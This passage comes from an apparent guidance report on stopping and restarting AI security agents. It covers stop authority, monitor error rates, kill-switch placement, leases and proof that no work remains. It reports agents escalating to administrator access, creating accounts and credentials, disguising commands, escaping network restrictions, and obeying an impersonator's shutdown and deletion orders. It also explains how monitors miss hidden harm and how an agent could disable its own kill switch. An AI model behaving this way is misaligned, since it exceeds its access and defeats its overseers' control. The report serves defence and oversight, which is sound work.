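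Stopping a tool can also allow irreversible harm. If an intruder could destroy the backups while the containment agent is off, that damage counts toward *C*, and it may be right to keep a suspect tool running under close watch.

#### Repeated false alarms

With *p* at 8.3 per cent, one alert in twelve is real, and the other eleven stops are unnecessary. The twelve stops cost $600,000 and prevent $600,000 of harm, but the company still loses in practice because people stop paying attention. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic slipped a dangerous command into the approval requests that 1,053 paid testers saw while using its coding agent. The testers blocked about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

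Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Same Operation, Different Permission* that users who meet repeated false denials may disable the safeguard or give the agent broader permissions. They did not measure this risk, but it is plausible. A company could add the resulting damage to *C*, the cost of a stop. If that doubled *C*, the threshold would rise to about 17 per cent. Reducing the cost of a stop is a better remedy. In the table, read-only mode lets staff act on an alert that has only a one in fifty chance of being real, and they lose much less if it is false.

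False alarms may also be deliberate. An attacker who learns what triggers the stop can use it to switch off the defence, so repeated false alarms from the same source deserve their own investigation.

#### A bad estimate of *p*

The rule depends on a good estimate of *p*, and people estimate it badly because they forget how rare real trouble is. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an AI model reviewing a coding agent's commands wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions and missed 17 per cent of dangerous ones. If a tool takes 100,000 actions and one in a thousand is dangerous, the reviewer flags 83 of the 100 dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones. A flag then has a 17 per cent chance of being real, and staff should stop the tool. If only one action in ten thousand is dangerous, the reviewer flags about 8 dangerous actions and the same 400 harmless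 ones. A flag then has a 2 per cent chance of being real, and staff should check first, although the alert would look the same to the duty officer in both cases.

Few organisations know how often their own AI tools misbehave. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 raised an alert of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the monitor, and no real conversation raised an alert of the highest severity. That suggests a very low rate of misbehaviour in ordinary coding, though the count excludes anything the monitor missed. The rate may well be higher for a containment agent that reads emails written by attackers.

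Asking an AI model to explain the alert may not help much. Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators of the July incident, told Fortune (2026) that the AI analysis they used was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

A procedure can avoid relying on the estimate by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for paged staff has that effect. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also allows up to 30 minutes between detection and alert, so an hour may pass before anyone pauses anything. That delay is tolerable for slow harm, but at Knight's average rate of loss, even half an hour would have cost more than $300 million. OpenAI seems to accept that some harms require a faster response, since its stated goal, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*,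 is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

### Hard limits and monitors that judge

Either a *hard limit* or a *judging monitor* can trigger an automatic stop. A hard limit is a fixed rule that software enforces, such as a spending cap, a maximum of ten machines isolated per hour, or a list of forbidden destinations. A judging monitor is an AI model that checks whether the agent's actions look wrong.

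Hard limits are predictable and need no estimate of *p*, because software can detect with certainty that the tool has isolated an eleventh machine. It can't detect the reason. If a worm is spreading through 200 machines, the company wants that eleventh isolation, and halting the agent would help the worm spread. It is better to hold the next isolation and page somebody who can raise the limit.

Limits also work poorly when they apply to the wording of a command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a routine command for tidying up a software project that deletes temporary files in one folder but the source code and its history in another, because it runs instructions stored in the folder. A limit on the number of files deleted would catch this, but a list of forbidden commands would not. OpenAI similarly advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect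 it limits.

A monitor that uses judgement can take context into account, but it makes enough mistakes to matter. Anthropic reports that the fast first stage of its two-stage reviewer, working alone, missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless ones. Adding a slower stage that reasons about each flag cut wrongful blocks to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could easily be 10 or 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action.

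Approving requests is especially difficult in security work, where the same action can be a defence or an attack. Jing and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers can tell permitted requests from forbidden ones, using 1,215 requests whose correct answers came from conventional access-control software. The best model was right 99.1 per cent of the time. Another wrongly refused 174 of 767 permitted requests, and a third approved 261 of 448 forbidden ones. Adding the over-strict model as a second check after the best one prevented one wrongful approval but blocked 171 more permitted requests, so a second monitor doesn't always help.

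When the same researchers asked a small model for a structured explanation, it gave no usable decision in about three quarters of the cases. The software blocked all of those actions, and they looked like refusals in the totals. A procedure for automatic stops should record a monitor's failure to answer separately from a warning, because the failure gives very little evidence about whether the agent is dangerous.

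Harm is even harder to catch when it is hidden from the monitor. Wu and colleagues compared six existing systems, most of them AI reviewers. On ordinary risky tasks, 14.8 to 21.2 per cent of runs ended in harm, rising to 35.3 to 94.1 per cent when the researchers hid the harmful step inside a tool that the command would call. Their own system runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and shows the reviewer what changed, which cut the rates to 6.7 and 7.8 per cent respectively. However, they built the hidden-harm test themselves and ran each task only once. The method also relies on undoing whatever the reviewer rejects, but a containment agent works on real laptops and accounts, outside any sealed copy.

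Monitors are also inconsistent. Axios reports that when Anthropic ran each of 40 simulated attacks past its sabotage monitoring ten times, the monitoring missed 20 every time, caught 8 every time, and raised alerts for the other 12 on only some attempts.

Even so, a tired human is not the better judge. The testers in the Anthropic study caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while the AI reviewer blocked 937 of them. Anthropic sells the product, and people may be more careful with their own company's systems than in a paid study, but the gap is very wide. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and a containment agent makes such changes constantly.

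Hard limits and reviewing models suit different findings. If an organisation can name an effect that must never happen, it should use a hard limit to prevent it. OpenAI likewise advises against relying on a reviewing model alone to prevent such an effect. Anthropic's reviewer is supposed never to approve sending data to outside parties, but it still has to recognise the attempt, so a company that needs certainty should also block the destination on the network.

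A judging monitor is better suited to starting a check, or to triggering a narrow, low-impact suspension while people investigate. OpenAI estimates that its own monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored. A hard limit can also be set on the number of actions the monitor blocks. Anthropic stops its coding agent after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session and hands over to a person. If no one is available, the software ends the process. A security team could set lower limits, since a containment agent that keeps attempting forbidden actions has probably misunderstood its task or is following someone else's instructions.

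## Who may stop the tool, and who may switch it back on?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in a post reprinted by New Business, advises organisations to decide who can stop an agent before they connect it to real systems or data. They should decide at the same time who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it and who reviews incidents. The NCSC adds that the people responsible should be "empowered and incentivised to intervene".

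Permission to stop the tool may not be enough to ensure that someone does. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026, and whose shirt tightened around his throat. Anyone could have pressed the marked stop button, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Such inaction is unusual, and Perez cites a study of public conflicts in which at least one bystander intervened nine times out of ten. Still, if everyone on a security team may stop the agent but no one is required to, some will assume a colleague is dealing with it. Each shift therefore needs one named person responsible for deciding whether to stop the agent.

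### The candidates

The times in this table are rough estimates for a company with a security team on duty around the clock.

| Candidate | What they can see | How fast they can act | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-call analyst, who handles alerts during a shift | The alert and the agent's recent actions, but often not what the business depends on | Minutes | Fears blame for an outage, and has more work while the agent is off |
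| Incident commander, who runs the response to one incident | Reports from every team involved | Minutes, once somebody has declared an incident | Wants to end the intrusion, so may keep a suspect agent that is helping |
| System owner, the manager who answers for the tool | What the tool is for and what it may touch | Minutes by day, perhaps hours at night | Chose or built the tool |
| Chief information security officer (CISO), the executive in charge of security | Risks across the company, but little technical detail | Half an hour or more, because somebody has to brief them | May have to defend the purchase and disclose the failure |
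| Automated monitor | Every action in its logs, and nothing outside them | Seconds | None of its own, but its makers may have tuned it to raise few alarms |
| Supplier | The model's behaviour across many customers, but not one customer's emergency | Seconds to switch off the model, possibly hours to notice the problem | Loses money and reputation by stopping its product |

The on-call analyst is the best person to order most stops, because nobody else can both respond quickly and investigate the alert, but the alert has to reach the analyst first. Hugging Face changed its alerting after the July intrusion so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

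An analyst may lack context, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on 27 June. The system owner can supply much of it in advance by writing down which targets the agent may touch. But the owner shouldn't be able to veto a stop, because they have the most to lose from admitting that the tool has failed.

IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should switch off AI that is embedded in business software. OpenAI explains that when a customer runs an agent on its own infrastructure, the customer manages the agent's credentials and access, while the vendor only provides the model. Switching off the model leaves those credentials valid, and the vendor can't restore them if the customer revokes them. Both should therefore be able to stop the agent without waiting for the other. When the vendor restores its service, the agent should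 stay off until the customer decides to restart it.

### The authority table

This sample is for the same company. In every row, one person may order the stop, and two must agree to reverse it.

| Measure | Who may order it alone | Who must be told at once | Which two may reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | On-call analyst, system owner or automated monitor | Incident commander | On-call analyst and a second analyst |
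| Suspension of one tool | On-call analyst, system owner or automated monitor | Incident commander and system owner | Incident commander and system owner |
| Suspension of one agent | On-call analyst, incident commander or system owner; the monitor only if the agent breaks a hard limit | Incident commander, system owner and any team that relies on the agent | Incident commander and system owner |
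| Suspension of the fleet | Incident commander or CISO; the on-call analyst if neither answers within five minutes | CISO, all system owners and the supplier | Incident commander and CISO |
| Lockdown of one agent | On-call analyst, after one confirmed action outside the authorised targets; otherwise the incident commander or CISO | CISO, system owner, legal staff and the supplier | CISO and system owner |

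An analyst can lock down a single agent without calling anyone, but has to call someone before suspending the fleet. Locking down one agent removes only part of the defence, and waking an executive first would give a compromised agent time to gain more access. Suspending the fleet may remove all the automated defence at once, so a five-minute delay is worth accepting. If nobody answers within that time, the analyst can go ahead with the suspension.

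The monitor can stop the tool but cannot restart it. This fits the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, under which organisations should prohibit agents from changing their own privileges and leave people to decide when an action needs human approval.

### One to stop, two to restart

The rules for stopping and restarting differ because a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken restart. Suppose an agent is dangerous, and each of two people independently has a 20 per cent chance of judging it safe. If either can stop it, it keeps running only when both are wrong, which happens 4 per cent of the time. If both must agree to stop it, it keeps running when at least one is wrong, which happens 36 per cent of the time. With the same chance of error, a dangerous agent comes back 36 per cent of the time if either person can approve the restart, and 4 per cent of the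 time if both must.

These figures apply only if the two people judge independently. Two analysts who read the same misleading summary will often make the same mistake, so the second analyst should look at the logs directly and should not report to the first.

Letting either of two people stop the agent causes more needless outages than requiring both to agree. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly suspecting a harmless agent, it will be stopped needlessly 19 per cent of the time when either can stop it and 1 per cent when both must agree. The restart rule then makes each outage longer, because the agent stays off until a second person is available. The best remedy is to keep stops narrow, so that a needless one does the company little harm. The company also has to keep a second approver on call, or staff will start sharing passwords to get around the rule.

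Abuse by an insider is harder to address. An analyst working with an intruder could suspend the containment agent just as the attack begins. Requiring two people to approve a stop would prevent this, but it would also let the same insider protect a compromised agent by refusing to agree. It is better to let one person stop the agent and make the stop impossible to hide. The system should notify the incident commander immediately and record the order where neither the analyst nor the agent can alter it. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* summarises the NCSC's interim advice on agents, which recommends logs that are immutable where possible. The system could also page the CISO if the same person orders a second stop within an hour, which would catch someone shutting down a fleet one agent at a time.

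Every stop should automatically trigger a review, so that being reviewed doesn't imply an accusation. Reviewers should ask whether the stop was reasonable given the evidence the analyst had then. Analysts may get no credit for stopping a dangerous agent, because the harm never happens, but everyone notices the outage if they stop a harmless one. Unless the organization promises not to punish stops made in good faith, waiting is often the safest choice for an analyst's career. The promise wouldn't protect an insider who stops an agent in bad faith.

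### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

When OpenAI's monitoring software finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the company's safety, security and research teams. Under a rule OpenAI adopted in August, they are "expected to pause the activity" if they "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive".

The word "expected" makes the rule a little weaker than some accounts suggest, because it leaves some room for an exception. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the procedures call for teams to "immediately pause" the run. The rule applies only alongside the monitoring that OpenAI requires for training and tests in which its more capable models use tools, and for any use of tools by its Astra model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that paged staff can end an experiment,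 so they don't have to wait out the half hour.

Under this rule, staff pause the agent when in doubt, whereas a rule requiring proof of harm would keep it running. The difference matters when the evidence is unclear, as early evidence usually is. In July, agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's system to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Staff who had to prove an intrusion before stopping anything could easily have spent that long collecting the proof. Requiring stronger evidence makes sense only where stopping the agent is itself dangerous, such as when it is holding off an intruder.

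OpenAI's rule has a weakness because "false positive" can mean two things. If the rule had existed on 27 June, staff could have called that day's alert a false positive because it came from a hacking test, and let the run continue. A company that copies the rule should count an alert as a false positive only if somebody authorised the action for that target, even when staff know which agent caused the alert.

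Thirty minutes may also be too long. On 26 June, agents obtained an administrator token for Artifactory at 20:15 and had used it to create two administrator accounts by 20:37. A company whose agent can disable accounts should probably allow only five minutes, or suspend that power while staff check.

The rule does not cover what happens if the three teams disagree or if nobody answers the page. Letting any one team order the pause would resolve a disagreement. For unanswered pages, OpenAI says it is working on software to terminate tests when paged staff don't respond within a short period.

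OpenAI's advice to other companies is more cautious about automation. Its guide for heads of security would limit automated response to "pre-approved, well-bounded containment actions" and leave people to judge material or ambiguous incidents. That advice is in some tension with the software OpenAI is building for itself, although that software would only end tests, not switch off anyone's defences.

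A company can use both ideas. If nobody answers by the deadline, software puts the agent into read-only mode, which the company has approved in advance and which keeps part of the defence working. People then decide whether to go further.

### False stop orders

An attacker who can't defeat a defensive agent may tell it to stop. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment where this worked. A researcher playing a stranger repeatedly asked an agent on the chat service Discord for private information, and the agent refused. The researcher then changed their display name to that of the agent's owner, Chris. The agent noticed that the user ID had not changed and refused again.

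The researcher next opened a new private channel under the same false name. The agent couldn't see the earlier conversation there, and it accepted the researcher as Chris. According to the case summary, it complied with orders to shut down, delete files and reassign administrative access. A screenshot shows the agent starting to prepare the shutdown, but it is unclear how far the shutdown went. The deletions were serious because the files held the agent's memory, tool settings and conversation records.

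This is one case, and several researchers had failed to impersonate the owner before somebody found the gap. In another test, an agent rejected more than fourteen attempts to override its rules with fake administrator tags. But an attacker can keep trying until one works.

Other agents can also pass on false orders. Shapira and colleagues describe a person who persuaded an agent to follow a shared set of rules and later added a "Security Test Day" to those rules. The agent then sent another agent a manipulative email meant to make it shut down.

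The researchers recommend verifying identity cryptographically or with more than one factor, and the joint guidance also calls for cryptographic signatures on authorised commands. Keeping the agent out of the decision is safer still. A stop order should go to the software that controls the agent's process and credentials, and that software should verify the sender. The agent then does not need to obey a chat message telling it to shut down. It can forward the message to the on-call analyst and continue working.

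An analyst can sign in with a physical security key at the start of the shift so that authentication doesn't delay an emergency stop. One touch of the key then sends a stop order. The software signs each order, which includes the sender, target and time, so that nobody can reuse an old one.

If someone claiming to be the CISO calls at 3 a.m. and demands a shutdown, the analyst doesn't have to verify the caller's identity before putting the agent into read-only mode, because the analyst already has the authority to do that. The analyst should look at the evidence. For any wider action that needs the CISO's authority, the analyst can call back on a known number.

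The stop mechanism must also work even if the agent has disabled the analyst's account, which a containment agent may well be able to do. Responders therefore need an emergency credential in a separate system that the agent can't reach, and using it should alert the whole team.

Restart orders need stricter checks than stop orders, because a false one could give an attacker back a powerful tool. Agents created administrator accounts at OpenAI in July, and two of those accounts would have satisfied a two-person rule if any administrator could approve a restart. A company should keep a fixed list of approvers where the agent can't edit it, and each approver should sign in from a separate device.

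### Before the tool comes back

Companies have little guidance for writing restart conditions. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none with a complete account of when operation may resume. In its technical report, OpenAI lists approval of restoration among the decision rights it is still clarifying.

The people approving a restart should be able to explain why the agent did what it did. OpenAI's restart on 7 July did not meet this standard, because staff had repaired a server without explaining the agents' behaviour. Rerunning the task without a fault is weak evidence that the problem is fixed, because agents can act differently even when their instructions appear identical. An agent that misbehaves in 3 per cent of runs has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 100 runs without a fault. If nobody can find the cause, the company should restart the agent only with powers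 whose misuse it could tolerate.

Staff should copy the evidence, including the agent's instructions, memory, logs and queued jobs, before they clean anything up. OpenAI's responders preserved the agents' files in July, which may have helped them link the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion sooner.

The restarted agent needs new credentials. The company may also have to replace the keys that sign them, because an agent with a stolen signing key can make its own credentials, as agents at OpenAI did on 19 July. The joint guidance also recommends being able to restore a version of the agent known to behave well, and requiring agents to prove they are running unmodified code.

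The tool should then regain its powers in stages. After the July incident, OpenAI first restored a limited way for its models to run code and then considered each workload separately. The agent from the 02:15 example, which mistook a traveller for an attacker, could spend a week in read-only mode while analysts compare its proposals with their own decisions. It could then isolate laptops with approval, and later without approval up to an hourly limit. The power to disable accounts, which it misused, should come back last. The NCSC suggests that organisations may want to start experiments with agents in office hours, when more people can watch, and they should take the same care when restarting one.

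A named person, usually the system owner, should sign a short record for each stage that states the cause, the powers restored, the remaining risk and the date of the next review. The second approver checks that record against the evidence. If the two disagree, the agent stays at its current stage.

An active intrusion may justify an exception. If the intruder is doing more harm than the agent is likely to do, the same two people could restart the agent before they know the cause. They should restore only the powers needed against the intruder, set a time for those powers to expire, and have an analyst watch the agent until then.

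## How is a running agent halted?

Typing "stop" into an agent's chat window only sends the agent a request. The harness adds the message to the text it sends to the model, so the model can't react until the harness next calls it. If the agent is halfway through a ten-minute script, the model may not receive the message until the script has finished. The model may then take "stop" to mean only the task it mentioned last. The agent's sub-agents have their own conversations and may never receive the message.

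An instruction can also disappear during a long task, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once and the harness may shorten older parts of the conversation. Turner reports that the NCSC raises this problem in its interim advice and tells organisations "do not rely on prompting alone". An agent may even carry on after recognising a good reason to stop, as Opus 4.7 did in Anthropic's test when it realised that its target was a real company.

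A formal cancel command is more reliable than a chat message, but it may also be only a request. Zhu and Wang point out that MCP, a protocol that connects models to tools, treats cancellation as cooperative, so an acknowledgement doesn't prove the work has ended.

Typing "stop" does little harm when an agent has made an innocent mistake, provided the officer then uses a stronger method to halt it. If an attacker may be controlling the agent, the officer shouldn't type anything, because the message could warn the attacker that a shutdown is coming.

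### Five places to stop an agent

A kill switch has to act on something the agent needs in order to work. One candidate is the *tool gateway*, a service that receives the agent's requests to use tools and can refuse them. Another is the *container*, an isolated part of a computer where a program runs with its own files and limits.

| Stopping point | What a stop there halts | What it misses | Who usually controls it |
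|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The agent's next step, if the stop command works properly | Requests already sent, sub-agents running elsewhere, scheduled jobs | The team that runs the agent, or the supplier if it hosts the harness |
| Tool gateway | New actions that pass through the gateway | Work that other services have accepted, and tools the agent can reach by another route | The company's security or platform team |
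| Process or container | A process stop halts one program; a container stop halts every program inside | Remote jobs, copies elsewhere, and a supervising program that starts a replacement | Whoever administers the machine or cloud account |
| Network | Contact with other systems, including data leaving the company | Changes to the agent's own machine, jobs already running elsewhere, and any route that nobody blocked | The network team or cloud provider |
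| Link to the servers running the model | New decisions by the model | Scripts and queued jobs that need no further decisions, and a harness that can switch to another model | The company at its end, the model's supplier at the other |

The harness has the most information about what the agent is doing, so it can stop the agent between steps. But Khan's tests showed that popular frameworks can report a run as cancelled while one of its actions still goes ahead. A company should use the harness's stop command but assume it may fail.

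For a containment agent, the tool gateway is probably the best single place to intervene. Most of the harm such an agent can do comes from tool requests, such as disabling an account or isolating a server, and the gateway can refuse those while still letting the agent read alerts. The NCSC suggests using proxies that add credentials to an agent's requests without revealing the credentials to the agent. An agent cut off from the gateway then has no copied key to use elsewhere.

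An agent that tests defences may write and run its own programs, which may never send a request through the gateway. In that case the container matters more than the gateway, because stopping the container ends everything running inside it.

The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately, and Turner reports that the NCSC thinks stopping the AI process may not be enough. Organisations should also be able to quickly restrict network access and cut communication between the agent and the infrastructure that runs the model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC's post of 20 August also advises running the agent, its supporting infrastructure and its model on separate systems where possible. This separation makes it easier to cut the link to the model without disturbing anything else, and it prevents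 an agent that breaks out of its own environment from automatically reaching the model's servers.

Cutting the model link is a fairly gentle measure, because firewall rules and disabled accounts stay in place without a model to maintain them. But it doesn't stop scripts that the model has already started. If a script is resetting 400 passwords, one a second, and the officer cuts the link after 30 seconds, the script will reset the other 370 unless somebody stops it separately.

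Cutting the agent's machine off from the network completely may lock out the responders and prevent the machine from sending its logs. Responders should keep open one management route that the agent can't use.

### Keeping the stop out of the agent's reach

A containment agent can disable a kill switch with its ordinary permissions. It might lock out the duty officer, isolate the server that hosts the control panel, or change the firewall rule that lets the stop command through. It could do this by mistake or because an attacker told it to.

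To check whether an agent could interfere with its own stop mechanism, the system owner lists everything the mechanism depends on, including the login service, the control panel, the network route and the register of running agents. The owner then checks whether the agent's permissions let it change any of them. If they do, the owner must remove either the permission or the dependency.

*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes a design for testing AI agents that follows this principle. The agents run inside a sandbox, a restricted environment. The monitoring, the records and the software that can stop the agents sit outside the sandbox but within a second, outer boundary. Testers may relax safeguards in the sandbox but not the outer boundary. Lu applies the same restrictions to agents that help run the tests, because those agents could misbehave too. A company that uses one agent to monitor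 another should likewise ensure that neither can alter the shutdown controls.

Simple controls can sometimes hold back a very capable agent. Lu argues that checking a safety condition may be easier than solving the agent's task, so a network rule can block internet access without any analysis of the agent's plans. This is a good reason to prefer simple stopping rules to an AI model's judgement. But the rule has to cover every route to the internet. On 20 September, the agent at OpenAI found a gap in such restrictions, and the NCSC advises organisations to use several layers of isolation and check them regularly. Axios reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop systems designed to evade a shutdown.

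### The halt, step by step

Suppose the agent that watches for stolen passwords has read an email containing an attacker's hidden instructions and begun to follow them. The 02:30 password reset is still queued, and a sub-agent is searching the mail server. The duty officer has ordered a lockdown.

1. Block new work. The tool gateway starts refusing the agent's requests, and the task queue and scheduler stop accepting jobs from it. If the officer began by killing the agent, a supervising program might start a replacement straight away.
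2. Freeze or end the running processes. This includes scripts the agent has started, on every machine where it has started them.
3. Cancel queues and schedules. The officer disables the 02:30 job but keeps a copy, because the job may show what the attacker wanted.
4. Stop the sub-agents. The one on the mail server may have started others, so responders have to follow the chain to its end.
5. Prevent a relaunch. Responders disable automatic restarts and block the agent on every machine that could run it. They also quarantine the email and any instructions saved in the agent's memory, since another agent that reads them could resume the attacker's work.
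6. Cut the agent's network access and its link to the model.
7. Save the evidence before anyone cleans up.
8. Verify that nothing is still running, waiting to run or able to sign in.

Responders revoke the agent's credentials while they carry out these steps. A prepared script should do much of the work in parallel, because a person doing it by hand at night could easily need half an hour. If confidential data is leaving the company, responders should cut the network connection first.

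Another exception is a task that starts when the agent stops. Lu's example is a program that checks for a regular signal from an agent and launches a task if the signal stops. Freezing the agent would trigger the task just as killing it would, so responders should disable the task first. Blocking the scheduler in step 1 disables the task if it runs through the scheduler, but not if the agent has hidden the program on another machine.

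Lu's *coordinated shutdown* depends on records that the company keeps before anything goes wrong. These records list the work each agent starts or delegates, including scheduled tasks, and the permissions used for it. The shutdown controller uses the records to find related work, cancel it, disable its schedules and revoke its access. Agents must not be able to edit the records or the controller. To avoid delaying an urgent stop, a separate verifier waits until after the shutdown to check for remaining processes, pending tasks and access.

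Lu doesn't report testing the proposed design, but the events at OpenAI in July support its emphasis on records. Good records might have shortened the search for leftover accounts and model versions, though agents that create accounts without permission are unlikely to register them. Lu warns that if records are incomplete, responders may have to interrupt unrelated tasks to be sure of stopping the right ones.

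Lu also proposes that a trusted replacement take over any essential service before the agent stops. That makes sense for a planned suspension, or when the agent has made a limited mistake. If an attacker controls the agent, waiting for a replacement gives the attacker more time, so the company will usually have to accept a gap in its defences.

### When to freeze and when to kill

Freezing a process suspends it and preserves its memory, which killing it would erase. For an agent, the memory worth saving is mostly in the harness, because the model generally starts afresh each time the harness calls it. The harness may hold the full conversation, the planted email, unlogged results, and a list of sub-agents. Responders may need that list to finish the shutdown, so freezing can be useful even if nobody plans to investigate later.

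A copy of the memory might show what the process was really doing. Ordinary logs may not be an adequate substitute, because an agent can disguise its commands, as some did in July.

Freezing the agent is therefore better when nobody knows why it misbehaved or when an attacker may be involved. Responders lose little by killing the process when the cause is clear and the logs are complete, as with the agent that mistook a traveller for an intruder.

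An ordinary freeze is unreliable if the agent has taken control of its machine, because another of the agent's programs could undo it. If the machine is virtual (simulated by software on a larger computer), an administrator can pause it from the larger computer and copy its memory and disk. The administrator can then switch it off without using any software the agent controls. On a physical machine, there may be no safe way to save the memory, but losing that evidence is better than leaving a compromised agent running.

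A frozen agent also keeps its credentials, and its connections may stay open until the services at the other end time out. If somebody unfreezes it to see what it was doing, it may resume where it stopped and send a half-finished command. Responders should copy the memory and kill the process without unfreezing it. The copy may contain passwords and keys, so it needs as much protection as they do.

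Neither method completes a change that the agent had begun. The agent may have removed an old firewall rule but not yet added the new one, which leaves the company exposed. Somebody has to look at the agent's last few actions and finish or reverse them by hand.

Investigators may want to leave the agent running so that they can watch it. Lu allows this in a test if the agent has escaped an inner sandbox but remains in a controlled environment, because evaluators may learn something from its next move. They must still stop it if it could affect real systems or if they can no longer monitor it properly. Under this standard, a containment agent can hardly ever be left running, because it works on real laptops and accounts from the start.

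### Leases, where silence means stop

A stop order may fail to arrive, especially if the emergency affects the network. A *lease* protects against this by letting the agent act only while a separate program, the controller, keeps renewing its permission. If the renewals stop for any reason, the permission expires. Zhu and Wang list leases and credentials that need regular renewal among the existing ways to limit how long an agent keeps its authority after its controller is lost.

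Suppose the lease lasts 60 seconds and the controller renews it every five seconds. The tool gateway checks the lease before every action, using its own clock. When the officer orders a stop, the controller sends the gateway a command to cancel the lease immediately. If the controller crashes or the connection fails, the lease expires between 55 and 60 seconds later. An agent that acts every two seconds could take up to 30 more actions in that time.

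A ten-second lease would reduce this to about five actions, but every agent would then halt during a short controller outage, such as a 30-second restart. With the 60-second lease, the agents would keep running through the restart.

The gateway has to enforce the lease. If the agent is responsible for checking the lease and stopping when it expires, the lease is no better than a typed instruction. Enforcement at the gateway still won't affect a script that has already started and needs no further approval. To stop the script, software outside the container also has to check the lease and freeze the container when the lease expires.

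The drawback of a lease is that a failed controller halts all healthy agents at once. A controller that is unavailable for 0.1 per cent of the time, in outages longer than the lease, would switch the agents off for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. That hardly matters for an agent that drafts reports, but stopping containment agents removes automated defence during the outage, and an attacker who can crash the controller can choose when that happens.

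A second controller would prevent some of these outages but make agents harder to stop. If either controller can renew the lease, a stop order that reaches only one of them has no effect, because the other keeps renewing. Both could check a shared list of stopped agents and refuse to renew when they can't read it, but then a failure of the list would halt every agent.

A better compromise for most security teams is to let the agent fall back to read-only mode when its lease expires. It can then still help analysts during the outage but can't change anything. If the agent handles very sensitive data, the company may prefer a complete stop, because a read-only agent could still leak it.

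### Proving that nothing can still happen

The last step of the halt requires evidence of quiescence, meaning that nothing left over from the stopped task is running or able to start. This is hard to prove when the work has spread across several services. Zhu and Wang define quiescence more precisely for one grant of authority at a time, such as the grant under which the agent investigates stolen passwords. That grant is quiescent when no service will accept another effect that depends on it, and when there is a record of every such effect that was still open at the shutdown or that a service accepted during the shutdown. Work under other grants may continue.

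The shutdown begins with a *cut*, a permanent entry in a central ledger that retires A. After the cut, nobody can issue new authority under A or expand existing authority. The cut doesn't block the services themselves, so each one has to receive notice of it and then install its own fence against A.

For any one service, let *c* be the cut, *f* the moment the service installs its fence, and *k* the moment it accepts an effect that depends on A. Quiescence requires that

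*c* comes before *f*, and every *k* comes before *f*.

An effect that was still open at *c*, or that the service accepted between *c* and *f*, also needs a signed receipt. Each service compares *k* with *f* in its own log, so the method works even if the services' clocks disagree.

In the example, the officer makes the cut at 02:15:00 and the company's directory installs its fence at 02:15:03. The agent's request to disable a second account arrives at 02:15:02, so the directory accepts it. Once the fence is in place, the directory writes a receipt, so the officer knows there is another account to check. A request that arrives at 02:15:04 fails, and so does the 02:30 password reset, even if no one remembers it.

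Messages between services must be tracked separately because queue checks can miss them. The mail server may correctly report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a message, and the directory may correctly report an empty incoming queue just before it accepts that message. The work then continues despite both reports. Zhu and Wang's protocol gives every message a unique identity and freezes the list of messages sent under A when the cut takes place. Each message on the list must then have exactly one outcome: a service accepted it into work that the protocol tracks, a fence rejected it, or it expired. Counting messages would not be enough, because a lost message and a duplicated one could cancel each other out.

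The protocol also covers work that rests on more than one grant. If grant A is retired but grant B would be enough by itself, the work may continue after a fresh decision authorises the same remaining operation under B. If the work needs both grants, retiring A ends it.

#### The tests

Zhu and Wang tested the design by building a ledger on a single computer and running 17 cases, with harmless records in place of real effects. In the main comparison, a separate worker process first confirmed that it had scheduled an effect. The test program then sent a cancellation, which the worker acknowledged before attempting the effect anyway.

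| Controls in place | Runs | What happened to the late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted both times |
| Cancellation and cut | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, cut and fence | 2 | Rejected both times |

The worker scheduled the effect before the controls diverged, so the comparison shows that the fence caused the difference in outcome. The fence also kept working after the researchers restarted the ledger, and it stopped a process that had opened the ledger before the cut. In two cases where evidence was missing, the program correctly returned "indeterminate".

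All 17 cases produced the outcomes that Zhu and Wang had set in advance. A second program, written separately to check the records, agreed with every result and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered and then resealed so that the digital fingerprints matched. The researchers chose each case to exercise a particular rule, so these results are not a success rate.

Finding services that can take part is harder. The company needs a complete list of the services where the agent's authority could have an effect, and each one must be able to account for its pending work and refuse requests according to the authority behind them. Zhu and Wang prove that if a service within the agent's reach can do neither, no observer can always tell correctly whether the authority is quiescent, so the only sound answer is "indeterminate".

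Many outside services probably fall into that category at present. A company can still apply the method to its own directory, gateway and scheduler. It should then list the outside services as unresolved and keep checking them for late effects, rather than record the shutdown as complete.

### What commercial kill switches do

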